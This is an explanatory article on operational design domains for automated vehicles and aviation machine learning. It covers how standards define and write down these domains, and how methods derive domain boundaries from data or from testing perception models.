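# Operational design domains and what they let developers claim about machine perception

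## What an operational design domain is and why perception claims depend on it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developer of an automated system intends it to work, such as road type, weather, light, speed and traffic. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry's development and testing tools, gives two examples. A low-speed shuttle may have an ODD of predefined urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway driving system may have an ODD of four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions only. The developer does not vouch for the system outside the declared conditions, where a self-driving vehicle has to hand control to a person or come to a safe stop.

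In *Defining the operating environment*, University of York guidance on assuring autonomous vehicles, Hawkins traces the limits to driving and perception. Water or ice on the road lengthens stopping distances, and a camera may work badly when bright sun hits it at an oblique angle. The limits of perception are harder to write down because most perception now relies on trained neural networks, and nobody can tell from inspecting a network which conditions it works in.

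### The definition on the road and in the air

The usual definition of an ODD comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (driving anywhere a person could). It defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which a system or one of its features is "specifically designed". An ODD may restrict environment, geography and time of day, and may require certain kinds of traffic or road to be present or absent. One of the standard's examples is a lorry that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by a prescribed route and only in daytime.

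The first edition of J3016, from January 2014, used the term "driving mode" more often, meaning a type of operation such as merging onto an expressway or crawling in a traffic jam. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), the second edition, replaced it with ODD in many of those uses. An ODD could cover place, weather and time of day as well as the manoeuvre.

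An ODD in this sense records what a developer designed for, not whether the design succeeded. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that J3016 never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", and proposes to separate the ODD from its written specification. The specification is a finite list of statements, but the ODD may contain infinitely many situations. Shakeri's example has three statements: the system operates on motorways, pedestrians are prohibited there, and the system drives at up to 60 km/h. A motorway in a midnight snowstorm satisfies all three, so it lies inside the domain unless a fourth statement excludes it.

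The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the SAE definition in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. EASA uses "operational domain" for the whole system and reserves "ODD" for a single AI/ML constituent, the part that contains the trained model. It makes this distinction because the conditions engineers write down for an aircraft system are not detailed enough for work on training data. For a camera that locates the runway during landing, the system's domain might include clear daylight and a range of distances from the runway, and the constituent's domain might add limits on image brightness and contrast. EASA also wants the constituent's ODD to state how values are distributed within their ranges and where the range of one parameter depends on another.

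The step from the larger domain to the smaller one is less settled. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) described it as poorly understood compared with the rest of aviation development. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still found that developers had no further guidance on defining either domain.

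### The declared domain, the real place and the present moment

Suppose a town buys a shuttle to run between its station and its hospital. The developer has declared an ODD of one fixed route, in daylight, with weather no worse than moderate rain. The *target operational domain* is the actual conditions on that route over a year, including fog in November, a Saturday market that spills into the road and a few days of snow. The *current operational domain* is the conditions around the shuttle at a particular moment, such as drizzle, failing light and a van parked half on the pavement at ten past four one afternoon.

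The town can compare the ODD with the target domain to find out how many days the shuttle will stand idle, and may discover that nobody considered the market. The vehicle itself has to compare the ODD with the current domain to determine whether to continue.

Hawkins says the developer must then show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and reaches a safe state when they don't. Developers present this in an *assurance case*, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The ODD defines that environment. Hawkins warns that if developers leave an important condition out of the ODD, they may never consider it in the rest of the assurance work.

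### Learning from examples in place of a specification

A perception function turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "there is a pedestrian here". To build one, people label a large number of images, the *training data*, for instance by drawing a box round every pedestrian. A training program runs a neural network on these images, measures how far its output is from the labels, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the average error. Developers hold back a second batch of images, the *validation data*, to compare versions of the model and choose settings. They keep a third batch, the *test data*, to estimate how well the finished model does on images that played no part in building it.

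Training, validation and test data have to be properly separate. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a runway detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five others. Their synthetic test images came from 79 further runways. If they had shuffled all the images together before splitting them, near-identical images of the same runway would have appeared in both the training and evaluation data, and a good score might have reflected only memorised runways.

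Engineers verify ordinary software against a specification. If a brake controller must respond within a tenth of a second, a tester knows what counts as a pass. For perception, an engineer can write "detect every pedestrian within 30 metres", but nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of the input. An image is a grid of numbers, and coats, postures, shadows and pushchairs vary too much for any list of rules to separate the grids that contain a pedestrian from those that do not. Developers use machine learning for perception largely because they cannot write those rules.

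Adding detail to the ODD does not solve this problem. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, argue from their work at Bosch that an ODD can only be a coarse description in human terms, because the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. In their account, developers use the ODD to decide where and when to collect data, and varied real-world recordings supply the details it leaves out. A claim about perception means little without an ODD, because the examples substitute for a full specification and the ODD determines which examples the developer needs.

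### The form of the claim

Such a claim has the general form *inside domain D, function f meets requirement R with confidence C*. For the shuttle, the claim might be that, inside the ODD, the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians within 30 metres, with 95% confidence. EASA's definition of "learning assurance", its term for the evidence it expects on trained models, is close to this form. EASA asks developers to substantiate, at an adequate level of confidence, that the constituent satisfies its requirements at a specified level of performance.

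In the simplest case, if the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of testing *n* independent pedestrians without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of one in 1,000, that chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 pedestrians. Testing that many without a miss would therefore support the shuttle's claim, provided that all four of its parts hold, and any of them can fail.

A written operational design domain (ODD) may omit a condition that matters. If nobody lists the angle of the sun, images with low sun in the lens count as inside the domain. EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that satisfies the ODD's existing parameters but would fall outside it if the missing parameter were added. The world can also change after the ODD is written. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are absent from many detection datasets, so a detector would generally class their riders as pedestrians.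 Even a complete list of conditions does not settle a claim about a detector's overall performance unless it includes how often each condition occurs. For example, a detector might miss one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and one in ten at night, under an ODD that permits both. Its overall miss rate is about 1.1% if a tenth of the pedestrians appear at night, and about 5% if half of them do. EASA addresses this by requesting distributions as well as ranges, while J3016's definition of an ODD contains no such request.

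The function f on the vehicle may differ from the f in the test. EASA distinguishes the trained model from the "inference model", the version engineers have adapted to run on the onboard computer. Evidence about one applies to the other only if the adaptation preserved the model's behaviour. As cameras age, the same network also receives different images of the same street.

A developer can meet the requirement R and still have a dangerous vehicle if R measures the wrong thing. Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard training counts every example equally, whereas for safety a rare error with severe consequences can matter as much as a frequent mild one. Small choices in the measure also change the result. Testers usually accept a predicted box if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5 of the area the two cover together. Dario and colleagues required 0.7 because landing calls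 for accurate positions, and a detector that passes at 0.5 may fail at 0.7. A network can also fail R without making the vehicle dangerous, for example if the car still stops when the network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that requires stopping.

The calculation of the confidence C above assumed independent test cases drawn from D in the proportions in which they occur. Three thousand frames of the same dozen people crossing the same street amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent cases. Abrecht and colleagues add that development data are only a sample of the real distribution and may differ from it systematically, and that more data of the same kind will not correct this error. C is also different from the confidence score that a network attaches to each detection. That score is an output of f, and neural networks often give high scores to wrong answers.

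### Three regions that do not coincide

To classify methods of monitoring a model in operation, Dario and colleagues distinguish three regions in the space of all images the camera could deliver. The first contains the inputs that satisfy the ODD. The second contains the *in-distribution* inputs, which resemble the training data; all other inputs are *out-of-distribution*. The third, the *model scope*, contains the inputs on which a particular model gives acceptably correct outputs. A developer would like all three regions to be the same. The table gives an example of each way in which they differ.

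| Satisfies the ODD | Resembles the training data | Model correct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | A new kind of road sign appears on a permitted street, and the network fails to recognise it |
| Yes | No | Yes | A pedestrian wears a carnival costume unlike anything in the training images, and the detector still finds them |
| Yes | Yes | No | An attacker alters an ordinary street image too slightly for a person to see, and the pedestrian disappears from the output |
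| No | Yes | Yes or no | A runway image shows an approach angle outside the declared limits, but the training set contains many like it |
| No | No | Yes | A detector with a daylight-only ODD and daylight training images finds a pedestrian under street lamps |

The runway row comes from LARD, a public dataset for runway detection. Dario and colleagues compared its 12,212 synthetic training images with the ODD they had declared and found that only 7,868, about 64%, lay inside it. They could check only the aircraft's position and attitude, since the images have no record of weather. They discarded the other 4,344 images before training. Their diagram places the in-distribution region wholly within the ODD because, in their view, developers should collect data to represent a domain they have already specified. The LARD training data fit that diagram only after they removed the images outside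 the ODD.

Each model has its own scope, even when two networks are trained on the same images, so retraining can change the scope while the ODD document stays the same. The scope can also exclude some in-distribution inputs. Deliberate attacks are a known cause of errors on such inputs, but Dario and colleagues note that it is rarely possible to understand why these errors occur.

The regions also differ in how fully anyone can check them. An onboard computer can compare position, speed or rainfall with the limits in the ODD if it has sensors for them. A statistical test can estimate how far an image departs from the training images. But checking that an image lies in the model scope requires the right answer for that image, which a vehicle on the road does not have. Dario and colleagues therefore call their definition of this region purely theoretical.

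Yet the claim about *f* means that the model scope covers nearly all of the ODD, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Test scores can support this only for inputs that resemble the training data. EASA's definition of generalisation has the same limit, since its "unseen data" come from the same distribution as the training set. For the part of the ODD that the training data do not resemble, the developer must collect more data or justify the claim some other way.

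## Writing the domain down as attributes and limits

Before anyone can compare data with an ODD, the developer has to write the ODD down. This involves choosing a taxonomy, picking the attributes that matter, giving each one a measurable limit, stating exclusions, and recording where the limit on one attribute depends on another. For example, a company might want to run robotaxis in the inner districts of a city, day and night, in most weather but not in snow. An engineer testing a vehicle against that description would not know which conditions "most weather" includes.

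### Choosing a taxonomy

A taxonomy is a tree of attributes that runs from general to specific. Developers can use it as a checklist when they describe a domain, and other people can read the description without learning a new vocabulary. *Road Vehicles* (2023), the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 34503, sets out a taxonomy for automated road vehicles. A level 5 system would have no limits to write down, so the standard applies mainly to level 3 systems, which rely on a person to take over when asked, and level 4 systems, which do not.

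| Branch | What belongs there | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Things with a fixed position | Zones, drivable area, junctions, special structures, basic road structures, temporary structures |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, air, light and data links | Temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, particulates, illumination, connectivity |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Traffic agents, the automated vehicle itself |

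A bridge that opens for ships belongs to the scenery, because its position stays the same even though its state changes.

Developers may stop at any level of the tree, but the ODD then includes everything below that level. A company that lists "rainfall" without further detail has included cloudbursts. If its system can handle only light rain, under 2.5 mm/h, ISO expects the company to specify the level that separates light rain from heavier rain. Similarly, once a developer names a zone, the ODD includes everything inside that zone except what the developer explicitly excludes.

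ISO also specifies a definition format for turning attributes into statements. Each statement includes something in the domain, excludes something from it or attaches a condition. Statements must be readable by people and have objective boundaries. Developers may add attributes if they put them in the right place in the tree, justify them and say how to measure them.

Much of this comes from a British document, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), also known as PAS 1883. It used the same three branches and informed the ISO standard. The British Standards Institution (BSI) then turned it into a companion to the ISO standard. The new version, *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (BSI, 2025), leaves out what the ISO standard now covers, explains the grammar of ODD statements, gives more examples,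 and adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users.

China's standard GB/T 45312-2025, *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), describes an "operational design condition", which combines the ODD with the state of the vehicle and the people on board. A description of the road alone could not express a level 3 system's need for an alert driver. OpenODC, an open-source project that transcribed the standard, counts 144 elements in seven categories, five of which cover the ODD.

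The Chinese regulator also specifies how the system must behave for each element. The system must be able to identify every listed element continuously, so a developer cannot set a limit on pothole size unless the vehicle can detect potholes and estimate their size. When the system recognises an element, it must carry on driving if the element is "allowed" and respond if it is "not allowed", for example by refusing to start. ISO asks developers to write attributes that let the system determine whether it is still inside its domain, but its standard does not include the monitoring requirements.

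The Chinese text takes its activation states from an older voluntary standard, GB/T 44721-2024. According to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, new mandatory rules supersede that standard, so the cross-reference will probably need revision.

### From "no heavy rain" to a limit

The robotaxi company's first draft excludes heavy rain without giving a threshold, and published definitions differ. The concept paper that preceded ASAM's OpenODD format defines heavy rain in one example as more than 5 mm/h with drops over 1 mm across, and elsewhere as more than 7.6 mm/h. Khastgir offers optional classes: light rain below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100, and cloudburst above that. On this scale, excluding only "heavy rain" would still permit violent rain and cloudbursts.

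The company's limit of "rainfall at most 7.6 mm/h" would still not meet Khastgir's specification, which requires the time interval and the spatial scale as well as the rate. Suppose rain falls at 60 mm/h for two minutes and the rest of the hour is dry. Those two minutes deliver 2 mm of water, so the rainfall is within the limit when averaged over the hour but exceeds it when averaged over the two minutes.

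| Averaging time | Highest reading | Class | Within 7.6 mm/h? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2 mm/h | Light | Yes |
| Ten minutes | 12 mm/h | Heavy | No |
| One minute | 60 mm/h | Violent | No |

Measured rainfall also depends on the instrument. Weather radar averages over an area, so a shower of 60 mm/h that covers a tenth of a radar pixel reads as 6 mm/h, even when the taxi is directly underneath it. A rain gauge measures one point, which may be streets away. If the gauge counts in steps of 0.2 mm, its one-minute readings can only be 0, 12, 24 mm/h and so on, so they cannot distinguish 7 mm/h from 8. Khastgir warns that rain at the vehicle's position may be much heavier than the stated average.

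The company therefore sets the limit at 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute and measured by a roadside gauge that resolves 0.01 mm and stands within 1 km of the vehicle. ISO would also let the company add a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain, so that a short burst does not end a trip. The company would then have to show that its detector works during those two minutes.

Even the worked examples in the standards leave gaps. Khastgir includes an ODD from the Capri project, an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. It permits rainfall "up to 10 mm/h" but specifies no measurement interval or area. The ODD appears as both a checklist and text. The checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", while the text allows both without a depth limit, so a tester working from the text would have a wider domain.

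For fog, Khastgir uses the meteorological optical range, the distance over which air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. If the range is *V*, the share of light that gets through a distance *d* is 0.05 raised to the power *d*/*V*. With a range of 200 m, about 47% of the light gets through 50 m of air and 22% gets through 100 m. These figures are for visible light, so they help in assessing a camera but are of little use for radar.

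Light levels need numbers as well. Khastgir defines day as above 2,000 lux and night as below 1 lux, with "low-ambient" light in between. Under these definitions, an ODD that permitted only "day" and "night" would exclude dusk and most lit streets, where the robotaxis would operate in the evening.

### The robotaxi's ODD

The company's ODD might now look like this. The numbers are invented; a developer would derive real ones from the service it wants to offer, from sensor tests or from recorded data.

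| Attribute | Permitted | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | One mapped area of 40 km² | Position on the map |
| Road type | Distributor and minor roads with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less; no motorways, slip roads or rail crossings | Map |
| Rainfall | At most 7.6 mm/h | One-minute mean, roadside gauge within 1 km |
| Snow and ice | None falling and none on the road | Roadside weather station and road-surface sensors |
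| Visibility | Optical range of at least 200 m | One-minute mean, visibility meter within 1 km |
| Light | At least 5 lux | Ten-second mean, light meter on the vehicle |
| Own speed | At most 50 km/h; at most 30 km/h if rainfall exceeds 2.5 mm/h or visibility is below 500 m | Wheel sensors |
| Traffic agents | Motor vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians | The vehicle's own perception |

In the speed row, the limit depends on the weather. It is 30 km/h if rain exceeds 2.5 mm/h or visibility is below 500 m, and 50 km/h otherwise. Khastgir notes that a plain checklist may fail to capture such dependencies, for example that motorways are acceptable only when there is no rain. The text format handles them with a line for exceptions.

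On a wet evening with 4 mm/h of rain, 900 m visibility and 12 lux on the street, a taxi doing 42 km/h meets the limit in every row except speed. It can return to the ODD by slowing to 30 km/h, because it controls its speed but not the rain. ISO gives a similar example, with a maximum speed of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain.

Shakeri gives the simpler rows a formal structure. A statement consists of an attribute, a comparison sign and a value, such as "rainfall ≤ 7.6 mm/h", and is true or false at a particular time and place. The comparison has to suit the attribute. "Road type > motorway" means nothing unless someone has defined an order for road types. ASAM's concept paper also requires a yes-or-no boundary, so someone has to classify every vague case as inside or outside before a program can use the ODD.

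In April 2025, ASAM (2025) released OpenODD 1.0.0, a common file format for such statements. Its data model defines how taxonomies, conditions and groups of conditions fit together, but users choose the taxonomy. A developer can write the ODD in YAML (a plain-text format that people and programs can both read), in a spreadsheet, or in ASAM's existing language for driving scenarios, and tools can convert between these formats. Named modules contain the conditions and mark them as included or excluded. The same model can describe the target and current operational domains, which makes it easier for software to compare either with the ODD.

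*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates YAML descriptions of this kind into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values that make all the formulas true at once. If the solver finds no such values for the ODD alone, the ODD contradicts itself and no situation could satisfy it. If the user adds the values of a particular situation, the solver's answer shows whether that situation lies inside the ODD.

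Their example is a parking assistant. It accepts spaces longer than 12 m on a curve, unless the surface has snow or a puddle *and* the space is on the hard shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. The solver rejects a 13 m space on a snowy shoulder but would accept a snowy one elsewhere on the curve, because the exclusion requires both conditions. The solver can't check whether the engineers intended that, or detect a limit that they set too high or forgot to write.

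### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

The robotaxi table does not mention hail, so whether hail is inside the ODD depends on the definition mode. In a *restrictive* ODD, the developer lists what is allowed and excludes everything else, while in a *permissive* ODD, the developer lists what is forbidden and includes everything else. The midnight snowstorm that satisfied Shakeri's three statements about a motorway was inside the domain only because the statements were read permissively.

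ASAM's concept paper works out what happens to a condition nobody mentioned. The answer depends on whether it appears in the taxonomy.

| Condition that the ODD does not mention | Restrictive | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| In the taxonomy | Outside | Inside |
| Missing from the taxonomy | Outside | Outside |
| Missing at first, then added to the taxonomy | Outside | Inside |

The last row shows a hazard of permissive definitions. ASAM gives the example of a taxonomy with four classes of rainfall, to which somebody later adds "cloudburst". A permissive ODD that refers to this taxonomy would then include cloudbursts, although nobody had edited the ODD or tested the vehicle in a cloudburst. The second row is also uncertain. A design paper for the driving-scenario catalogue MUSICC, which ASAM quotes on this point, describes it as unclear whether a permissive ODD covers a feature that the taxonomy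 lacks.

ASAM recommends the restrictive mode for the ODD as a whole. This mode fits SAE International's definition better, since a developer is unlikely to have "specifically designed" a system for something it did not foresee. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) leaves the permissive mode out of its ODD language for now. ASAM still sees a use for the permissive mode in very wide ODDs, where a list of everything allowed would be long. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that the modes can apply either globally or to single attributes, so a developer can mix the two. The robotaxi company could be restrictive about weather and permissive about the buildings along the street.

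The terms "permissive" and "restrictive" are easy to confuse. In an ODD, "we allow X" typically states a restrictive definition, though lawyers would call "the court allows X" permissive language.

A restrictive ODD protects less than its name suggests. It excludes conditions its list doesn't cover, but under ISO's inheritance rule, listing an item also includes everything below it. Excluding a condition changes only what the developer claims, not how the vehicle behaves. If the table has no row for hail, hail is outside the ODD, but the company has specified no instrument to detect it, so the taxi will keep driving into the hail unless a monitor for some other attribute happens to react.

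Some incompleteness is unavoidable because, as ASAM acknowledges, a list of attributes can never be exhaustive. A language for defining ODDs can only make an ODD complete relative to its taxonomy, so that every listed element is either inside or outside the ODD.

### Object classes

The list of road users is the hardest attribute to write. Road users can't be placed on a scale, so a developer has to name the classes one at a time. For rainfall, a single limit of 7.6 mm/h determines whether any rate is inside the domain, including rates that nobody has recorded in that city.

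Even the definitions in the standards are open-ended. ISO defines a traffic agent as "anyone who uses a road", including pavements and other adjacent spaces. It describes vulnerable road users by example, "such as" motorcyclists, cyclists, pedestrians, horse riders, and people with disabilities or reduced mobility. Khastgir requires animals among the agent types, and the Capri ODD permits "animals" without specifying which, so the term covers dogs, deer and swans. BSI's 2025 guide lengthens the list, but it cannot include a type of vehicle that nobody has sold yet, which electric scooters once were.

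Named classes also cover varied cases. Under the inheritance rule, "pedestrians" in the robotaxi's table includes small children, people on crutches and someone lying in the road, whether or not the company thought of them.

Excluding a class of road user helps at the planning stage. ASAM compares an imaginary vehicle whose ODD excludes cyclists with a city where every kind of traffic except lorries is expected. The vehicle also cannot handle snow, fog or dense traffic, all of which are expected there, so ASAM concludes that it may not drive in the city in automated mode. The comparison must keep top speed separate from the speed of surrounding traffic. The vehicle's top speed of 50 km/h does not rule it out of a city where traffic moves at up to 60 km/h, provided it can cope with faster traffic around it.

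An exclusion is harder to apply on the street. A gauge can detect that rain has passed the limit without the camera, but to detect a cyclist, the vehicle relies on the same perception function that its developer did not design for cyclists. The Chinese rule on "not allowed" elements requires the system to identify such an element and respond to it. A developer who excludes cyclists from the ODD therefore still needs examples of them in the training and test data, unless something physically keeps cyclists off the road.

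The robotaxi company could close the list with a catch-all that sets a minimum height, such as "any other object at least 20 cm high", and require the vehicle to stop for any such object in its way. The perception function would not have to name these objects, but it would have to detect them, and the company would have to show that it does. The catch-all also does not help predict movement, because a child who may run into the road can be the same height as a bollard.

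### Agreeing on the words

Volkswagen is among the companies that use OpenODD. *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM’s Technical Seminar 2026* (Iggulden, 2026) reports on a talk by Andreas Richter, who manages ODD work at Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles. The company uses OpenODD at MOIA America, its autonomous-mobility affiliate, and is testing self-driving ID Buzz vans in Hamburg, Munich, Oslo and Austin. It has its own detailed taxonomy, and its tools check that taxonomy and the modules built on it, handle several languages, connect to software for scenarios and requirements, and search map data for new places to operate. Volkswagen helped write OpenODD, so its use of the format is weak evidence that other manufacturers will adopt it.

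Richter complained that the industry is not always clear about the terms "ODD", "taxonomy", "service area" and "scenario". For the robotaxi company, the taxonomy is the tree it started from, the ODD is the table of limits, and the service area is the set of streets where it sells rides. A scenario adds behaviour, such as a cyclist swerving round a parked van in the rain. If the company called its 40 km² service area its "ODD", readers would not learn its limits for rain, light or cyclists.

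The standards add to the confusion. ISO states that the target operational domain will often be larger than the ODD, and shortly afterwards that one can generally expect the ODD to be larger. In China, OpenODC's developers complain, much as Richter does, that each manufacturer declares its conditions in its own format and terminology, so regulators and test laboratories cannot compare them directly. They also point out that GB/T 45312 has no official machine-readable version.

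International rules do not yet specify a taxonomy either. In May 2026 the UN working group on automated driving listed "ODD description taxonomy" among the topics that the original texts of UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 did not address, according to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The group's draft guidance explains how to define an ODD but creates no new obligations. Until the group takes up the topic, two manufacturers can describe the same limits with different trees of attributes, and the authority has to work out whether they match.

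## Drawing the boundary from data or from the model's performance

An engineer writing a table like the robotaxi company's has to know beforehand which conditions matter and how the limit on one depends on another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider such dependencies almost impossible to define in advance when they involve processes as complex as weather. Their method, from the German Aerospace Center, computes the boundary from recorded conditions instead. Another approach is to test the trained model and put the boundary where its performance becomes unacceptable.

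### Computing the boundary from recorded conditions

Each recording becomes a point whose coordinates are its attribute values. The simplest region to draw around these points is their *convex hull*, the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Suppose the robotaxi company has recorded drives at 50 km/h in dry weather and at 30 km/h in 7 mm/h of rain. The hull also contains the point halfway between them, 40 km/h in 3.5 mm/h of rain, although no taxi ever drove that fast in that much rain and the written ODD forbids it.

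A convex hull is a *polytope*, a region with flat sides described by linear inequalities. An engineer who already knows the speed rule can join two polytopes, one for rain up to 2.5 mm/h and speeds up to 50 km/h, and the other for rain up to 7.6 mm/h and speeds up to 30 km/h. But this requires the expert knowledge that the data were supposed to replace. Christensen and colleagues therefore accept polytopes for domains written by experts but reject them for domains built from data.

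Their own method gives each recorded point an influence that fades with distance:

1. Engineers label each record as inside the domain or known to be outside it. They set some inside records aside for calibration and merge near-duplicates among the rest, which become the *anchor points*.
2. Each anchor gives any condition *x* a *local affinity* αᵢ(*x*), which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 along a bell-shaped curve, the *kernel*. Kernels are wide where anchors lie close together and narrow round isolated anchors.
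3. The program combines the local affinities into one number, α(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(*x*)).
4. The program checks this number at every point known to be outside. If any exceeds a chosen cap, the program takes the worst one, narrows the kernel that contributes most there, and repeats until all of them are under the cap.
5. The calibration records set the threshold. With a budget of 10%, a future record from the same source has at most a 10% chance of falling below it. A condition is inside the ODD if its combined affinity reaches the threshold.

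Suppose a condition has a local affinity of 0.6 to one anchor, 0.5 to another and almost none to the rest. Its combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, higher than either anchor gives alone. With 99 calibration records and a 10% budget, the threshold is the tenth-lowest affinity among those records. If the threshold is 0.75, the condition is inside the boundary.

Suppose the engineers had known that this condition was outside the ODD and had capped the combined affinity there at 0.1. If each adjustment halves one kernel's variance, it squares that kernel's local affinity at that point. The first adjustment reduces the 0.6 to 0.36 and the combined affinity to 0.68. Four more, alternating between the two kernels, reduce the combined affinity to 0.52, 0.35, 0.18 and then 0.08. Narrower kernels also lower the affinity of neighbouring conditions that belong inside, though in tests on artificial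 domains this excluded at most 5% of the held-out points that had been inside. The cap applies only at the outside points supplied, so a dangerous region with no samples can stay in the ODD.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial domains whose true shape they knew, with 1,000 anchors in each. The table shows how much the method's domain overlaps the true one, as a share of the total area the two cover.

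| True domain | Kernel method | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate discs | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Curved band | 0.775 | 0.338 |
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 |

The hull does slightly better on the ring even though it fills in the hole. Its errors lie deep inside the hole, while those of the kernel method lie in a thin band along the edges. The hull is also a weak baseline. A Gaussian mixture model, a standard method that fits several bell-shaped clouds to the data, ranked points from inside to outside more accurately than the kernel method on all five domains in that comparison. The kernel method has other advantages for an assurance case. The order of the records does not affect the boundary, and the adjustments in step 4 provably always end with every known outside point under the cap.

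More attributes make the problem harder. On a five-dimensional domain, a fixed threshold of 0.5 wrongly classified 86% of the outside points as inside. Calibrated thresholds largely fixed this, excluding at least 93.6% of outside points in tests that included the same domain. The method also needs distances between an attribute's values, which some attributes lack. To give "road type" a coordinate, someone would have to decide whether a motorway is nearer to a slip road than to a residential street.

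The aviation tests used two systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one by climbing or descending (vertical) and the other by turning (horizontal). With a 10% budget, the calibrated threshold was 0.9923 for the vertical system, which had 622,110 anchors, and 0.9861 for the horizontal system, which had 385,925. More than 99% of the conditions the method accepted belonged to the known domain. However, it accepted only 59% of the known domain's test conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of either domain.

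The 99% figure comes from an easy test, because both known domains are boxes of permitted ranges and even a convex hull of points in a box stays inside the box. A harder test removed from the vertical data the region where the aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in height and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of held-out points from that region, and the kernel method wrongly accepted 4.2%. The kernel method's rate fell to 0.55% when it was given the region's other points as known outside points.

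Each of these systems takes a few numbers as input. For a camera, the same method would draw a boundary using rain, light and speed, but two images with the same values can differ in everything else. Christensen and colleagues also stress that the boundary reflects where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the robotaxis often drove into low sun and the detector often failed there, low sun would still be well inside the ODD.

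### Testing the model to find its actual domain

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a 2024 position paper from the University of York, Ryan and McDermid object to any domain that developers define only in human terms. A neural network processes arrays of numbers, so the conditions that are hard for it may differ from those that are hard for people, such as fog. Their example is a detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus. An ODD that permits city streets includes painted walls, and the developer could not have foreseen the error from limits on rainfall or road type. They write that adding detail to such an ODD may "plug a few more holes" but may also give false confidence.

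Ryan and McDermid propose that developers use the human-written domain to design the model, then examine the trained model to find its actual domain, and analyse the gaps between the two for hazards. They would retrain only where a gap is dangerous and no other measure deals with it better, since retraining can change the model's domain and force changes to the safety design. They offer no procedure for finding the trained model's domain. Somebody would have to translate the network's internal representation into real-world terms, and they admit that they are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be".

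Their "actual domain" is close to the model scope. Nobody can check it on the road, but in testing engineers know the right answers and can at least map it along attributes they can vary. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, mapped it for three vehicle detectors. They took 7,481 labelled street images and digitally added fog, darkness, rain, falling snow and lying snow, in 4,201 combinations of type and strength. A detector passed a combination if its F1 score, which penalises both missed vehicles and false alarms, was at least 0.65.

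The three detectors passed 3,007, 2,266 and 489 of the settings, and disagreed on 62.5% of the settings. In one mixture of fog and darkness, only the detector with the best clear-weather score failed. When the researchers used one detector's boundary to predict another's results, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with 0.95% when they used the detector's own boundary. These results support Ryan and McDermid, because a single weather limit in an ODD cannot describe what all three detectors can do.

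Developers can map a boundary without testing every combination of conditions. Three kinds of weather at nine strengths each give 729 combinations. A program called ALONSO fits a statistical surface to the scores so far and tests the setting that should settle the most undecided cases. It stopped after 69 tests on average, and in 188 of 190 runs it misjudged at most 5% of the passing settings and at most 5% of the failing ones. In the other two runs, only six or 13 settings failed and the program missed one in each run, so it can miss a small dangerous region.

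The results can be converted into the terms of a written ODD. Under the formula for the artificial fog, a strength of 0.25 corresponds to an optical range of about 200 m, the robotaxi company's limit. But the pass mark, an F1 of 0.65, is low for a safety claim. A detector with that score misses 35% of vehicles if it makes as many false alarms as misses. Li and colleagues also do not establish whether the boundaries hold in natural weather on new routes. Their method would not have found the painted bus, because they varied only attributes that people had chosen.

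*Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) measures how far away a model can still detect objects reliably, and finds that this distance tends to shrink as visibility worsens. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) treats conditions as similar when the detector responds to them similarly, even if they look different to people.

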